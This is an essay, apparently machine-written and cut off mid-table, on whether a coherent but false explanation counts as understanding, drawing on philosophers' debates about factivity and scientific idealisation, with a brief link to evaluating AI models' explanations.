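# Whether a system that gives coherent but false explanations understands, and what that means for evaluating AI models

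## What is understanding, and how does it differ from a coherent explanation?

To understand something is to see how its parts fit together and depend on one another. A mechanic understands engines, and a commuter may understand why the trains are late. Philosophers study understanding in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, and in the philosophy of science, where many regard it as the aim of research. Modern epistemologists mostly neglected it in favor of knowledge. Interest revived near the end of the twentieth century, largely through the work of Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021).

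People usually test whether someone understands something by asking them to explain it. Teachers do this in oral exams, and evaluators do it with AI models. But an explanation can be orderly, persuasive and sincere, and still be false. What the person or model giving it understands, if anything, depends on what understanding is.

### Kinds of understanding

*Understanding* (Grimm, 2009) starts from three ordinary sentences: "Mary understands that her class starts in an hour," "Mary understands why the coffee spilled," and "Mary understands the New York City subway system."

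The sentence about the class is an example of understanding-that, which adds little to knowledge. "Mary knows that her class starts in an hour" means nearly the same thing. If there is a difference, "understands" sounds more tentative, as though the speaker were open to correction.

Understanding-why means understanding why a particular thing happened or is so. Grimm imagines a woman in a café who knocks her table with her knee and spills her coffee. An onlooker who sees the knock and recognises it as the cause understands why the coffee spilled.

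Mary's understanding of the subway is objectual, meaning that she understands a whole subject matter. Combustion, American history and the motion of the planets can also be understood in this way. Someone can know a lot about the subway, such as its history and routes, and still not know how it works. On Grimm's account, that person lacks a sense of how the subway's parts depend on one another.

Grimm thinks that understanding the spill and understanding the subway are more alike than the grammar makes them seem. Someone who understands why the cup fell over rather than staying upright sees what the difference depended on, and that is already a very small system with parts that could have been otherwise. The difference in size still matters for false explanations. An explanation of one spill may involve only one cause, but an explanation of a whole subject contains hundreds of claims, so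 its author can be wrong about some and right about the rest.

(Philosophers also write about understanding words, other people and practical skills. Those raise problems of their own, and little here depends on them.)

### What grasping adds to knowing

Understanding seems to be more than a lot of knowledge. The standard example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, is a student who memorises many facts from a textbook. The student knows a great deal but seems to understand very little.

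Someone can also know why a single event happened without understanding why. Suppose Mary was not in the café, and a reliable friend tells her that a knock to the table spilled the coffee. She now knows the cause, but she might, at least in principle, be unable to say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether the cup would have gone over with no knock at all. In a passage quoted in Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Duncan Pritchard describes a father who correctly tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy believes him but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Adults can be in the same position. In *Understanding and veritism*, Pritchard (2024) considers someone who gets the correct answer from a recognised expert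 but can make no sense of it. He thinks that person should keep inquiring.

Philosophers call the missing ingredient "grasping", a metaphor that many of them leave unexplained. Grimm tries to explain it. A hand can grasp a baseball by closing around it, or grasp a lever by working it back and forth and feeling what moves. He suggests that mental grasping resembles working the lever. To grasp how a system fits together is to be able to anticipate how a change in one part would, or would not, change another. The philosopher James Woodward similarly proposes that someone who understands can answer the question "What if things had been different?"

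Alison Hills gives a more specific account, listing six abilities a person needs to understand why something is so. In the case of the burnt house, the person can follow someone else's explanation of the fire and explain it in her own words. She can infer from the faulty wiring that a fire was likely, and she can give the wiring as the reason when told about the fire. She can also draw both kinds of inference in a similar case, such as a barn with an overloaded cable. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and the boy has hardly any of them.

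Some philosophers doubt that grasping is anything more than knowing. Amber Riaz holds that grasping why something is so is just knowing why, and Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial", since scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. Grimm questions whether Pritchard's boy even knows why the house burned down. Christoph Kelp objects to the emphasis on manipulation by imagining an all-knowing being that never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He argues that such a being would surely still understand everything. This objection seems weaker than it first looks, because the being could have these abilities without using them. Much of the dispute is about what it takes to count as knowing. Whoever is right, someone who can only repeat "faulty wiring" is worse off than someone who can say what sound wiring would have prevented,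 and an examiner hopes to detect this difference.

### Explanation, coherence, unification and truth

An explanation here means an answer to a why-question that makes a claim about something the event or fact depends on. It is still an explanation if that claim is false.

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought of scientific explanations as arguments. To explain why a metal bar rusted, one states the initial conditions (the moisture in the air, what the bar is made of) and a law connecting such conditions with rust, and then derives the rusting from them. Jaegwon Kim objected that, on this account, the explainer only arranges sentences he already accepts, so that "all action takes place within the epistemic system". Kim thought that an explanation should instead capture a relation in the world, such as the one between the moisture and the rust. His objection matters here because a person can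 arrange sentences very well even when they don't match the world.

An account is coherent when its sentences are consistent and support one another, whether or not they are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* lists three components that philosophers usually find in coherence: logical consistency, explanatory relations (one sentence explains another) and inductive relations (one sentence makes another more probable).

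An account has the virtue of unification when it derives many apparently unrelated facts from a few assumptions, where a rival would need a separate assumption for each. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher built theories of scientific explanation on this idea (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*).

Truth differs from both. An account is true if things are as it represents them. In one philosophical tradition, coherence is what makes a claim true, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherence theorists typically don't belong to that tradition. They hold that coherence gives people a reason to believe something, so a highly coherent belief can still be wrong. Philosophers call a state *factive* if a person can be in it only when what she takes to be so is true.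 Knowledge is the standard example, since nobody can know that the Titanic sank in 1912 unless it did.

Pritchard's example of a house fire shows that a coherent explanation can fall short of understanding. In this version, the owner believes an arsonist burned the house down, when the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard thinks the owner plainly does not understand why his house burned down, and it is hard to disagree.

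In a more detailed version of the case, the owner had received a threatening letter, somebody had broken a back window, and a shed in the next street had burned a week before. His claim that an arsonist started the fire names a cause, so it is an explanation. It is coherent because its claims are consistent, the arsonist's grudge explains both the letter and the fire, and the burnt shed makes a second fire more likely. It is also unified, since one man with a grudge accounts for all four events. It is more unified than the true explanation, because the wiring accounts only for the fire and leaves the letter, the window and the shed as unrelated misfortunes.

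The owner can even answer what-if questions. He will tell you that if the police had arrested the man after the shed burned, the house would still be standing. That follows from his account, but it is wrong, because the wiring would have burned the house down anyway.

The owner has *intelligibility*, Wayne Riggs's word for a grasp of how the parts of an account fit together, whether or not the account is true. Grimm calls much the same thing *subjective understanding*. In his example, a shaman in a café watches a cup of coffee spill and believes that he willed it. People have humoured him for years, so he has some misleading evidence for his powers, and he "sees" that the cup would have stayed upright if he had not willed it to fall. Grimm grants that the shaman has accomplished something in making sense of the scene, but reserves *objective understanding* for people whose picture is also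 more or less correct. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligibility ever counts as understanding, particularly when it concerns a whole subject rather than a single event like the fire.

The boy knows the true cause of the fire but can do almost nothing with that knowledge, while the owner can do a great deal with a false explanation. If Pritchard is right about both, neither of them understands why the house burned down. Yet the boy would pass a test that checked only for the correct answer, and the owner would pass one that checked only for a coherent explanation.

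Asking the owner how sure he feels wouldn't help either. Hempel warned that an answer can clear up a person's puzzlement and still be worthless to science. Work by the psychologist Frank Keil supports this. He found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong.

### What an explanation can be false about

It is obvious what the explanation in the burnt house example is about, but with other explanations it often isn't. In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and they urge anyone who asks whether a machine understands to specify both. For false explanations, three targets are worth distinguishing.

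One is the world: fires, spills, planets. The owner's explanation is false about the world.

Another target of understanding is a theory or a story. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Priestley held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but Grimm accepts that Priestley understood phlogiston theory. Hannon makes the same point about astrology, and adds that a creationist may understand the theory of evolution without believing it. In these cases, a person has to get the content of the theory right. Hannon notes that it is a fact that Geminis and Libras make a great match *according to astrology*. The same words can therefore be right about one target and wrong about the other. "Wood burns by giving off phlogiston" is false about wood but states the theory correctly. A student who wrote that, according to phlogiston theory, burning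 wood combines with oxygen would misstate the theory, even though the chemistry is about right.

The remaining target is the explainer's own reasoning. Suppose an insurer asks the owner how he concluded that it was arson, and he says the letter convinced him. That may be true. But if he had disliked the man for years and blamed him before opening the letter, his account of his own reasoning is false, even if there really was an arsonist. He could also accurately report how he reached a mistaken conclusion.

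All three targets are relevant to language models. A language model is a neural network that engineers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They train it further on people's judgements of its answers to make an assistant such as ChatGPT. Because people have written explanations of almost everything, the model can produce an explanation of nearly any subject, including its own reasoning. But the explanation most likely to come next in a text may be false, and people disagree about whether such a system can grasp anything at all.

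A person or a machine can give a false explanation without believing it. An owner who knew that the wiring had caused a fire, but told his insurer that an arsonist had, would understand the fire well. The insurer could not tell this from the story alone.

When a person or a language model gives a coherent but false explanation of something, does the explainer understand that thing, only something else, such as a theory about it, or nothing at all? This raises a practical question for anyone evaluating an AI model: how much evidence does a coherent explanation provide that the model understands what it is explaining?

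## Does understanding require truth?

The owner of the burnt house didn't understand why it burned down, because he was wrong about the cause of the fire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about understanding-why treat it as obviously factive, meaning that it requires truth, much as knowledge does.

Whether understanding requires truth is harder to settle for the understanding of a whole subject, called objectual understanding. Someone who understands the French Revolution has hundreds of beliefs about it, and some of them are probably false. If she thinks that the Bastille fell on a Monday (it was a Tuesday), she may still understand the Revolution very well. If she thinks that the Bastille was a ship, we might doubt that she does. The question is then how many of her beliefs have to be true, and which ones.

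### Three strengths of the requirement

*Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief* (Carter and Gordon, 2016) compares three answers. On the weakest view, a person can understand a subject even if none of her beliefs about it are true. On the strictest, all of them must be true. Moderate factivity, the view in between, requires her central beliefs about the subject to be true but allows peripheral ones to be false.

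Hardly anyone defends the strictest view, that understanding a subject requires having no false beliefs about it. This view would explain why understanding is worth having, but it would also make understanding extremely rare, since a leading historian who misdated one minor treaty would not understand her own period. People also say that one person understands a subject better than another when the only difference is that the other has a few more false beliefs, and they don't conclude that the other understands nothing.

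Jonathan Kvanvig is the main defender of moderate factivity, and Carter and Gordon side with him. Duncan Pritchard also thinks that understanding requires truth, although Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, notes that Pritchard's account is not about whole subjects. Kelp counts John Greco, Stephen Grimm and Peter Lipton on the same side, and Linda Zagzebski, Wayne Riggs and Catherine Elgin on the other. The next section covers Elgin's argument from science.

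Zagzebski comes closest to the weakest view. Carter and Gordon call her "tacitly committed" to it because she allows that some understanding involves no true beliefs. But in a passage that Kelp quotes, she also writes that rival representations of reality can be "better or worse, more or less accurate", so she still cares about the facts. The weakest view, as its critics describe it, is more extreme than anything she seems to have intended, so the arguments against it apply less strongly to her.

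### Zagzebski's reasons

In *Recovering Understanding*, Zagzebski (2001) proposes that understanding is the comprehension of structures that are not propositions, such as a car, a piece of music or someone's character. People can represent these structures with mental images and diagrams as well as statements. A diagram of an engine is more or less accurate, rather than true or false like a sentence, and two very different diagrams of the same engine can be equally good. She thinks theories can be like this too. If two competing theories give equally good understanding of the same thing, and they can't both be knowledge, then understanding is not a form of knowledge and does not require true belief.

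In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, Grimm (2006) reconstructs another of Zagzebski's arguments. It holds that to understand is to see how pieces of information fit together, and that a person can see only what is open to her mental view, which is her own information and the links within it. The conditions for understanding are therefore internal: her beliefs have to be consistent with one another, and she has to be able to tell that she understands. Zagzebski calls the second condition transparency. She writes that one may know something without knowing that one knows it, but "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

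If understanding is transparent, meaning that a person who understands can always tell by reflection that she does, then it can't require her beliefs about the world to be true, because nobody can tell by reflection alone that such beliefs are true. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, rejects transparency but accepts that reflection alone can't establish truth. The owner of a burned house, for example, can't work out just by thinking whether arson or the wiring caused the fire.

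Grimm also cites experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues, in which infants of seven to ten months saw a bean bag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if nobody was there than if they saw a person. Grimm takes this to show that the infants had grasped that the bag's flight depended on somebody throwing it. If he is right, infants can understand a little about why the bag moved without thinking about their own understanding. Consistency isn't so easy to check from within either, since people can hold contradictory opinions about a subject such as taxation for decades without noticing.

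Zagzebski's remaining reason is that the truth can be too complicated to help. Objects falling in a vacuum near the earth speed up by about 32 feet per second every second. That is not strictly true, because it ignores the pull of everything except the earth, but she thinks that for most purposes people understand more by believing it than by struggling with the full story. She may well be right, but the figure is very nearly correct, and a person who believed that falling objects sped up by three feet per second every second would not understand much about falling. The example supports tolerating small inaccuracies, but it does not show that understanding requires no true beliefs.

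### The arguments against the weakest view

People sometimes take back a claim to have understood something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who says she thought she understood a subject, but her recent grade suggests otherwise. The objection is that such retractions would make no sense if false beliefs were no obstacle to understanding.

This is a poor example because the student's beliefs may just as well have been disconnected as false, and Zagzebski would agree that a student with disconnected beliefs never understood. A fairer test would use beliefs that are coherent but false. Suppose a man learns the history of his town from an old chronicle and works out how all the feuds and marriages fit together. An archivist then tells him that a Victorian clergyman made the whole thing up. The man will say that he only *thought* he understood the town's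 history, not that he understood it until the archivist told him.

Still, retractions are evidence about how people use a word, and people use words loosely. Allan Hazlett has pointed out that someone rescued from a forest may say he "knew" he was going to die, yet hardly anyone infers from this that knowledge can be false. So retractions count against the weakest view but don't refute it.

People also appeal to facts when they disagree about who understands something. Carter and Gordon imagine someone who credits a friend with understanding quantum mechanics, and a third person who disagrees because she believes the friend's books were shams full of false information. Carter and Gordon think this disagreement would make no sense if a person could understand with nothing but false beliefs. Quantum mechanics is a poor example because it is itself a theory. If the books misstated it, the friend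 has the content of the theory wrong, and that would disqualify him even if truth about the physical world didn't matter. But the argument works with bees. A person who learned everything he believes about bees from a fraudulent beekeeping manual does not understand bees, and the fraud is a good reason for saying so.

Carter and Gordon add that, on the weakest view, two people could deny each other's every belief about a subject and still understand it equally well. Taken literally, such a pair is hard to construct. Suppose Ada believes that the earth stands still, that the sun moves, and that if the earth stands still then the sun moves. Ben denies all three. On a logician's reading of "if", denying the last claim means accepting that the earth stands still and that the sun doesn't move. But Ben also denies that the earth stands still, so he contradicts himself and, by Zagzebski's own standard,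 doesn't understand.

People with rival theories can still agree about a lot. A follower of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the earth at the centre of the heavens, can agree with a follower of Copernicus about where Mars appeared last night and disagree about why. The objection is that they can't understand the planets equally well when only one of them is right about what orbits what. Zagzebski holds that people with rival theories can understand equally well, and Kelp shows how to accept this without giving up on truth. He measures someone's understanding of a thing by how close she comes to complete and well-connected knowledge of it. Two people with incompatible theories can be equally far from that, for instance because one knows more facts and the other has gone deeper into fewer. They would not understand equally well just because their theories were equally tidy.

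Coherent delusions are the most serious problem. Suppose a drug makes someone believe an elaborate, consistent story about the events around her. On the weakest view, she could understand those events, however little the story had to do with them. Real delusions tend to be patchy, so philosophers invent more coherent ones. Arguing against Elgin, Kelp describes a political scientist who has carefully researched a recent political event, and a brain in a vat that has had exactly the same experiences and beliefs, although there are no other people in its world and the event never happened there.

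Kelp thinks that the scientist understands the event better. He argues that understanding something is a kind of access to it, and that access requires a connection. A hidden contradiction or missing link can't explain the difference, because the brain's beliefs are as orderly as the scientist's. A defender of the weakest view has to say that the brain understands the event just as well, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that unless they already held the view.

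Someone who thinks understanding doesn't require truth could still require more than coherence. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker proposed that a person understands a thing if she knows what it is and can make reasonable sense of it. Grimm used his story of the shaman in the café to test this proposal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version about a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a woman trip and believes he caused her fall. His friends and family humour him, as people humoured the shaman, so he has some reason to trust his powers. He knows that she fell and his explanation makes sense to him, but he plainly doesn't understand why she fell.

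Baker could reply that the psychic is not being reasonable. But suppose that since he was four, his family has paid actors to fall over whenever he frowns at them. His belief that his frowns make people fall is then about as reasonable as anyone's belief that a switch turns on a light, yet he still doesn't understand why a stranger tripped on the kerb. To exclude him, Baker would have to count an explanation as reasonable only if it was roughly correct, and she would then have a truth requirement after all.

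### Is "intelligibility" only another name?

The psychic has still made sense of something. Philosophers who think understanding requires truth usually say that people like him have only intelligibility.

Carter and Gordon illustrate this with a juror at a murder trial. The defence lawyer tells a coherent story that he made up. The juror had been confused about how the evidence fitted together, and now she can see how it might. Carter and Gordon accept that she has gained something. They think intelligibility is probably necessary for understanding but not sufficient, which would explain why people are tempted to see understanding where there is none.

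This may just rename the dispute rather than settle it. Both sides can agree on everything that happened to the juror, yet one calls the result understanding and the other calls it intelligibility. The encyclopedia defends the second label with an analogy. One could call a false belief "subjective knowledge", but one would no longer be talking about knowledge, and perhaps the same is true of "subjective understanding". This will only convince someone who already thinks that understanding, like knowledge, requires truth, which Zagzebski denies. The labels also don't sort the philosophers neatly, since Riggs, who supplied the word "intelligibility", is on Kelp's list of opponents of the truth requirement.

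The reply doesn't refute anybody, but the difference it marks is real. Suppose that, in the lawyer's story, the victim's business partner committed the murder and fled along the coast road. The juror works out that a camera at the petrol station should have recorded his car. She checks, and it didn't. A juror with the true story would have looked at the right camera. Both jurors reason equally well within their stories, but only the second can rely on hers to learn about anything outside it. Anyone who wants to say that both understand the murder will need another word for what the second one has. Ordinary speakers seem to reserve "understand" for the second juror, since the first, on hearing that the lawyer had invented everything, would say that she had only thought she understood.

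In *Understanding Understanding*, Janvid (2014) is reluctant to give purely subjective understanding any special standing in epistemology. That seems a little harsh. The juror knew which camera to check because she could see what followed from the story, whereas when she was confused earlier, she had nothing to check.

### What makes a belief central?

Little remains of the weakest view, and almost nobody defends the strictest. Moderate factivity therefore looks like the natural position, though its reliance on the word "central" is its weak point.

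Kvanvig thinks that a delusion about a subject always includes some false central belief, while an expert's mistakes are mostly peripheral. But he has said little about how to tell central beliefs from peripheral ones. Gordon (2019), who wants to make the view more plausible, complains in *Elgin on understanding* that its defenders have relied mostly on "aphorism and analogy". Without an independent test, we could first decide whether someone seems to understand, and then call her mistakes central or peripheral to match.

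Daniel Wilkenfeld answers that it depends on the context. According to Carter and Gordon, he agrees that a person understands something only if her central beliefs about it are true, but thinks practical considerations determine which beliefs are central. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his wider account of understanding, which is also contextual, with a student who counts as understanding the material in an introductory history class. He no longer counts as understanding it among a panel of experts, although he knows just as much as before. Grimm similarly guesses that a person who was right about 40% of how the House of Representatives works might count as understanding it at a cocktail party, but that people would doubt it in an exam.

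This fits the way people talk. A ship's navigator who wants to know where a star will be at midnight doesn't care whether the earth turns or the sky does. The belief that the earth stands still is peripheral for her purposes, so a colleague who holds it can understand the heavens perfectly well. That belief is central for engineers sending a probe to Mars, and by their standard he understands very little. This is a sensible way to decide whom each group should consult, but a less satisfying way to decide whether the man understands the heavens. Adam Carter has objected that whether someone understands need not depend on context in this way. The history student has some understanding of history and the experts have more, and their presence in the room only makes the gap easier to notice.

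Gordon proposes a test that depends less on who is asking. A belief is central to someone's understanding of a subject if getting it wrong would make her significantly less reliable at making predictions or working with information about that subject. Thinking that Socialist Realism began in Russia in 1931 rather than 1932 would hardly affect what else she could work out about modern Russian history. But suppose she wrongly believes that Abel, a relative who has spent years in prison, committed a series of murders. Most of what she thinks about his character and motives depends on that belief, so it is central to her understanding of him.

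Gordon considers someone who uses higher mathematics only to analyse football statistics. Her narrow use of mathematics shouldn't determine which mathematical beliefs count as central for her, so Gordon suggests that the test should cover a suitably wide range of predictions, including ones she never makes.

Testing a wide range of predictions matters in Ptolemy's case. His system predicts fairly well where the planets will appear in the sky, so an astronomer who cared only about positions might never discover that believing in a motionless earth causes problems. But the system also keeps Venus closer to the earth than the sun is, which means Venus should never look like a nearly full disc. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does.

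If centrality is defined by reliability, a false belief that never led to a wrong prediction would not be central, however fundamental it sounded. Truth would then matter only because false beliefs usually make people unreliable, and one could reasonably ask why Gordon doesn't require reliability instead of truth.

Moderate factivity also implies that someone who is right about almost everything in an enormous subject, but has a single false central belief, does not understand the subject at all. People would not normally say this about her. Kelp avoids the problem by treating understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, context determines only how much understanding a person needs before others can say, without qualification, that she understands. Primary school teachers discussing an exam may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, though a committee hiring a biology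 professor would not say so of the same child. *Explicating objectual understanding* contains a similar proposal, in which a person's degree of understanding depends partly on how well her theory fits the facts. Truth still matters on these accounts, because false beliefs leave a person with less understanding, and a thoroughly deluded person has little or none. This seems a better way to state the truth requirement than listing beliefs that must be true.

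Truth is not enough either, according to Kelp. He imagines the founder of a sect who, out of superstition and self-interest, makes up a theory of some biological phenomenon and data to support it. By a fluke, he arrives at exactly the beliefs that a biologist has reached by careful research. The beliefs are all true, and his are as coherent as hers. Kelp thinks that the two understand the *theory* equally well, but that the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because nothing connects the founder's inventions with it.

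### Ptolemy and Westeros

The distinction between a theory and the thing it is about also helps with a puzzle that Carter and Gordon raise. Helena learns about Ptolemy in an astronomy class and loves the elegance of his model. She reads all of his *Almagest*, carefully maps the epicycles, the small circles on which his planets move as they travel round the earth, and gets a perfect score in the exam. Mark has read each of George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire* novels ten times, and he can explain the bloodlines and grudges of the families fighting over the throne of Westeros.

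It would be very odd to deny that Helena understands Ptolemy's astronomy, even though it wrongly holds that the earth stands still, or that Mark understands the politics of Westeros, even though Westeros doesn't exist. If people can understand subjects whose central claims are false, moderate factivity seems to be wrong.

Carter and Gordon reply that Helena and Mark needn't have any false beliefs. Helena can believe that *according to Ptolemy* the sun goes round the earth, and that is true. Similarly, when a teacher leading a discussion of Plato's *Parmenides* states Plato's claims, "according to Plato" is implied even if she doesn't say it each time. But Helena avoids false beliefs only if she does not also believe Ptolemy's claims outright. So Carter and Gordon propose that a person understands a false theory only if she understands it *as false*, meaning that she believes, at least in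 the background, that its central claims are false.

Carter and Gordon then describe two versions of Helena. One knows that the earth goes round the sun and understands the Ptolemaic view. The other is so fascinated by the model that she is blind to the evidence for Copernicus and believes the solar system really is as Ptolemy described it. She has done the same reading, drawn the same maps and got the same perfect score. Carter and Gordon conclude that the second Helena does not understand the Ptolemaic view, which they find "just as it should be". In the same way, a reader who thinks Westeros is a real place does not understand its politics.

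That is hard to accept, because the believing Helena can do everything with the theory that the other Helena can. If asked where Ptolemy's model would put Jupiter in ten years, they will give the same answer by the same route. The believing Helena also has all the same qualified beliefs, because she knows what Ptolemy held. She just has some false beliefs about the planets as well. Carter and Gordon grant that her mistaken belief that the theory is correct may not be part of the subject. They trace the trouble to the unqualified beliefs that come with it, such as her belief that the sun goes round the earth. But that is a belief about the sun, and it doesn't make her wrong about Ptolemy. Carter and Gordon themselves mention a student who does have a coherent delusion about the theory, because he thinks that Ptolemy put the moon at the centre of everything and has built an elaborate picture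 on that mistake.

They also consider a Helena who is waiting for more evidence before making up her mind. They credit her with "dispositional understanding", which becomes active once she decides that the theory's central claims are false. So when Copernicus convinces her, she comes to understand Ptolemy's theory properly without learning anything new about it.

Janvid's counterexample is a Marxist historian who wholeheartedly believes the Marxist account of how a Swedish king lost his throne. The historian must have some basic facts right, such as that Sweden was a monarchy before and after. But Janvid argues that trusting the theory more than it deserves does not impair the historian's understanding. Janvid makes a related point about philosophers who defend competing positions in an unresolved dispute. They can't all be right, but if someone settled the question, it would be unreasonable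 to tell the losers that they had never understood what they were arguing about.

The history of astronomy is a further problem for Carter and Gordon's "as false" criterion. Astronomers worked with Ptolemy's system for about 1,400 years, and most of them believed that the earth stood still. By this criterion, none of these believers understood the system, including Ptolemy, who built it. The first people to understand it would be the ones who rejected it. An astronomer who used the epicycles only for calculation, with no opinion about whether the earth moved, would do slightly better than Ptolemy by this criterion, since he would be in the same position as the undecided Helena. The criterion also conflicts with Grimm's verdict that Priestley understood phlogiston theory, since Priestley believed it. If the people who invented and used these theories didn't understand them, it is difficult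 to say who could have explained them to anyone else.

Carter and Gordon take a matching view of true theories. Stella is a creationist professor who reads the scientific journals and teaches advanced seminars on evolution, where students and colleagues admire her grasp of how the theory fits together. She believes that the theory is false because of her faith. Carter and Gordon deny that she understands evolutionary theory, mainly because she can't use it to learn about living things. She concludes that, according to the theory, *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she still believes that it didn't. Together with the verdict on Helena, this means that a person who has an opinion about a theory understands it only if her opinion is correct.

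By 2019 Gordon was less sure about Stella, and wrote that it is "not obvious" that Stella fails to understand evolution. Gordon also considered the suggestion that Stella understands the doctrine but not the phenomena it describes.

This suggestion gives a much more natural result for Helena. If she believes Ptolemy's theory, she understands the theory but not the solar system. This is consistent with moderate factivity and doesn't require anyone to understand anything "as false", because her central beliefs about the theory are true while those about the solar system are false.

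Greco makes the same point by distinguishing the object of understanding from its vehicle. Grimm explains the distinction with a map of Midtown Manhattan. A visitor normally uses the map to understand how the streets are laid out, so the streets are the object and the map is the vehicle. But she could also study the map's colours and lettering, and then the map would be the object. In the exam, Ptolemy's theory was the object of Helena's understanding. When she uses it to make sense of the planets, it becomes the vehicle, and it represents them inaccurately.

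A reader who took the novels about Westeros for history would be wrong about the books as well as the world. He could still explain why the Starks don't trust the Lannisters, but he would miss every explanation that involved the author, such as that the author needed a character to die before the end of a volume.

Gordon's treatment of Copernicus suggests a way to decide whether Ptolemy understood anything about the heavens themselves. Copernicus was wrong about the sun's absolute position in space, and she accepts that he therefore did not understand the cosmos. But he did understand the narrower subject of how the earth and the sun are related, because his mistake did not affect his predictions about it. By the same reasoning, perhaps Ptolemy understood how the planets appear to move from the earth.

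Narrowing the subject in this way needs some care. Almost any false account gets something right, so a narrow enough subject can nearly always be found that its author understood. The owner of the burnt house may well understand why he received a threatening letter, but he wanted to understand the fire. Ptolemy may not have understood even his narrow subject. About every two years, Mars appears to stop among the stars, drift backwards for a couple of months and then move forwards again. Ptolemy could predict this, and he explained it by the motion of Mars on its epicycle. It actually happens because the earth, on a faster orbit closer to the sun, overtakes Mars. If the earth had stood still, as Ptolemy believed, Mars would not have appeared to drift backwards.

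## Do useful falsehoods in science show that truth is not required?

Modern scientists often work with claims they know are false, whereas Ptolemy believed his mistaken explanation of why Mars drifts backwards. Physicists ignore friction, economists assume that buyers always choose rationally, and biologists model infinitely large populations. Philosophers call these deliberate simplifications idealisations. They seem to help scientists understand a great deal, which challenges the view that understanding a subject requires true central beliefs about it.

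Catherine Elgin has developed the argument from useful falsehoods further than anyone. She is a non-factivist, meaning that she thinks people can understand a subject through central claims that are false. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), she argues that a truth requirement fits neither the way people attribute understanding nor the way science works. In *True Enough* (2017), she accepts that a good theory must be "tethered to the phenomena" it concerns, but denies that truth is the only acceptable tether.

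### Apes, orbits and dripping taps

One of Elgin's examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is a seven- or eight-year-old who believes that human beings descended from apes. Strictly speaking, according to Elgin, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. The child's belief is false and central to her picture of human evolution, so a defender of moderate factivity has to say that she doesn't understand it. Yet she is clearly better off than a classmate who thinks that humans never evolved, or that they evolved from butterflies. (Many biologists would call the shared ancestor an ape, in which case the child is right. But teachers tell children plenty of other things that aren't quite true, and Elgin could use any of them.)

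Elgin gives a similar example from astronomy. Ptolemy held that the earth stayed still, and Copernicus that it moved around the sun in a circle. Kepler changed the circle to an ellipse. Later astronomers gave up absolute space, and so described only how the earth and the sun move relative to each other. She thinks that people understood the planets better after each step, although none of these theories was strictly true.

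These examples show that understanding comes in degrees and that people can have some while being wrong about something important. They don't show that truth is irrelevant, because in each case the improvement in understanding came from getting closer to the truth. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues defend Elgin's side but set Copernicus aside, because they think a non-factivist needs a falsehood that gives at least as much understanding as any more accurate replacement would. Kepler's ellipse was more accurate than Copernicus's circle and gave more understanding, so the circle fails their test.

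Idealisations are better candidates because scientists keep them even when they have something more accurate. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, describes a model of water dripping from a tap. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line with no width and ignore gravity. This greatly simplifies the equations and shows why drops of quite different liquids have the same shape when they break off. A complete description of each drop, including nozzle size and gravity, would make that pattern hard to see. Elgin therefore thinks scientists should leave the detail out, and would have reason to do so even if their minds could handle it. Her main argument does not depend on this last claim, and a mind that could calculate every drop exactly could presumably also find the pattern by comparing the results.

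Elgin argues that a false model can reveal something real by *exemplifying* it, as a paint chip exemplifies a colour. A customer who knows how to use the chip attends to its colour and ignores its size and material. People who use a model also need to know which of its features to ignore. For example, textbooks draw the earth's orbit as an obvious oval, although its short axis is only about one part in 7,000 shorter than its long one. A reader who knows the convention learns that the orbit is an ellipse, and doesn't conclude that it is long and thin. Elgin calls a model "true enough" when the target shares the features the model exemplifies and those features matter for the purpose at hand.

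This account still requires some truth. A paint chip is useless if the paint in the tin is a different colour, and Elgin herself writes that "the regularities a model reveals are real and informative". Her opponents can accept this, but they disagree with her about whether the model's false parts belong to the scientist's understanding or only help the scientist reach it.

### The ideal gas law

Both sides have fought hardest over the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant). The usual derivation assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. In the 1870s the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected for them, and CSU East Bay's *Real Gases* gives his equation as

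(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

where a reflects how strongly the molecules attract one another and b reflects their size. For carbon dioxide, University of Calgary's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* lists a as 3.59 L² atm/mol² and b as 0.0427 L/mol.

Take one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K, a warm room, and put it in a one-litre bottle. RT is then 24.6 litre-atmospheres, so the ideal law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. But the molecules themselves use up 0.0427 litres, which raises the pressure to 25.7. Their attraction for one another lowers it by 3.6, and the result is 22.1. The same calculation for other volumes gives:

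| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.985 atm | 0.981 atm | 0.4% |
| 1 litre | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm | 11% |
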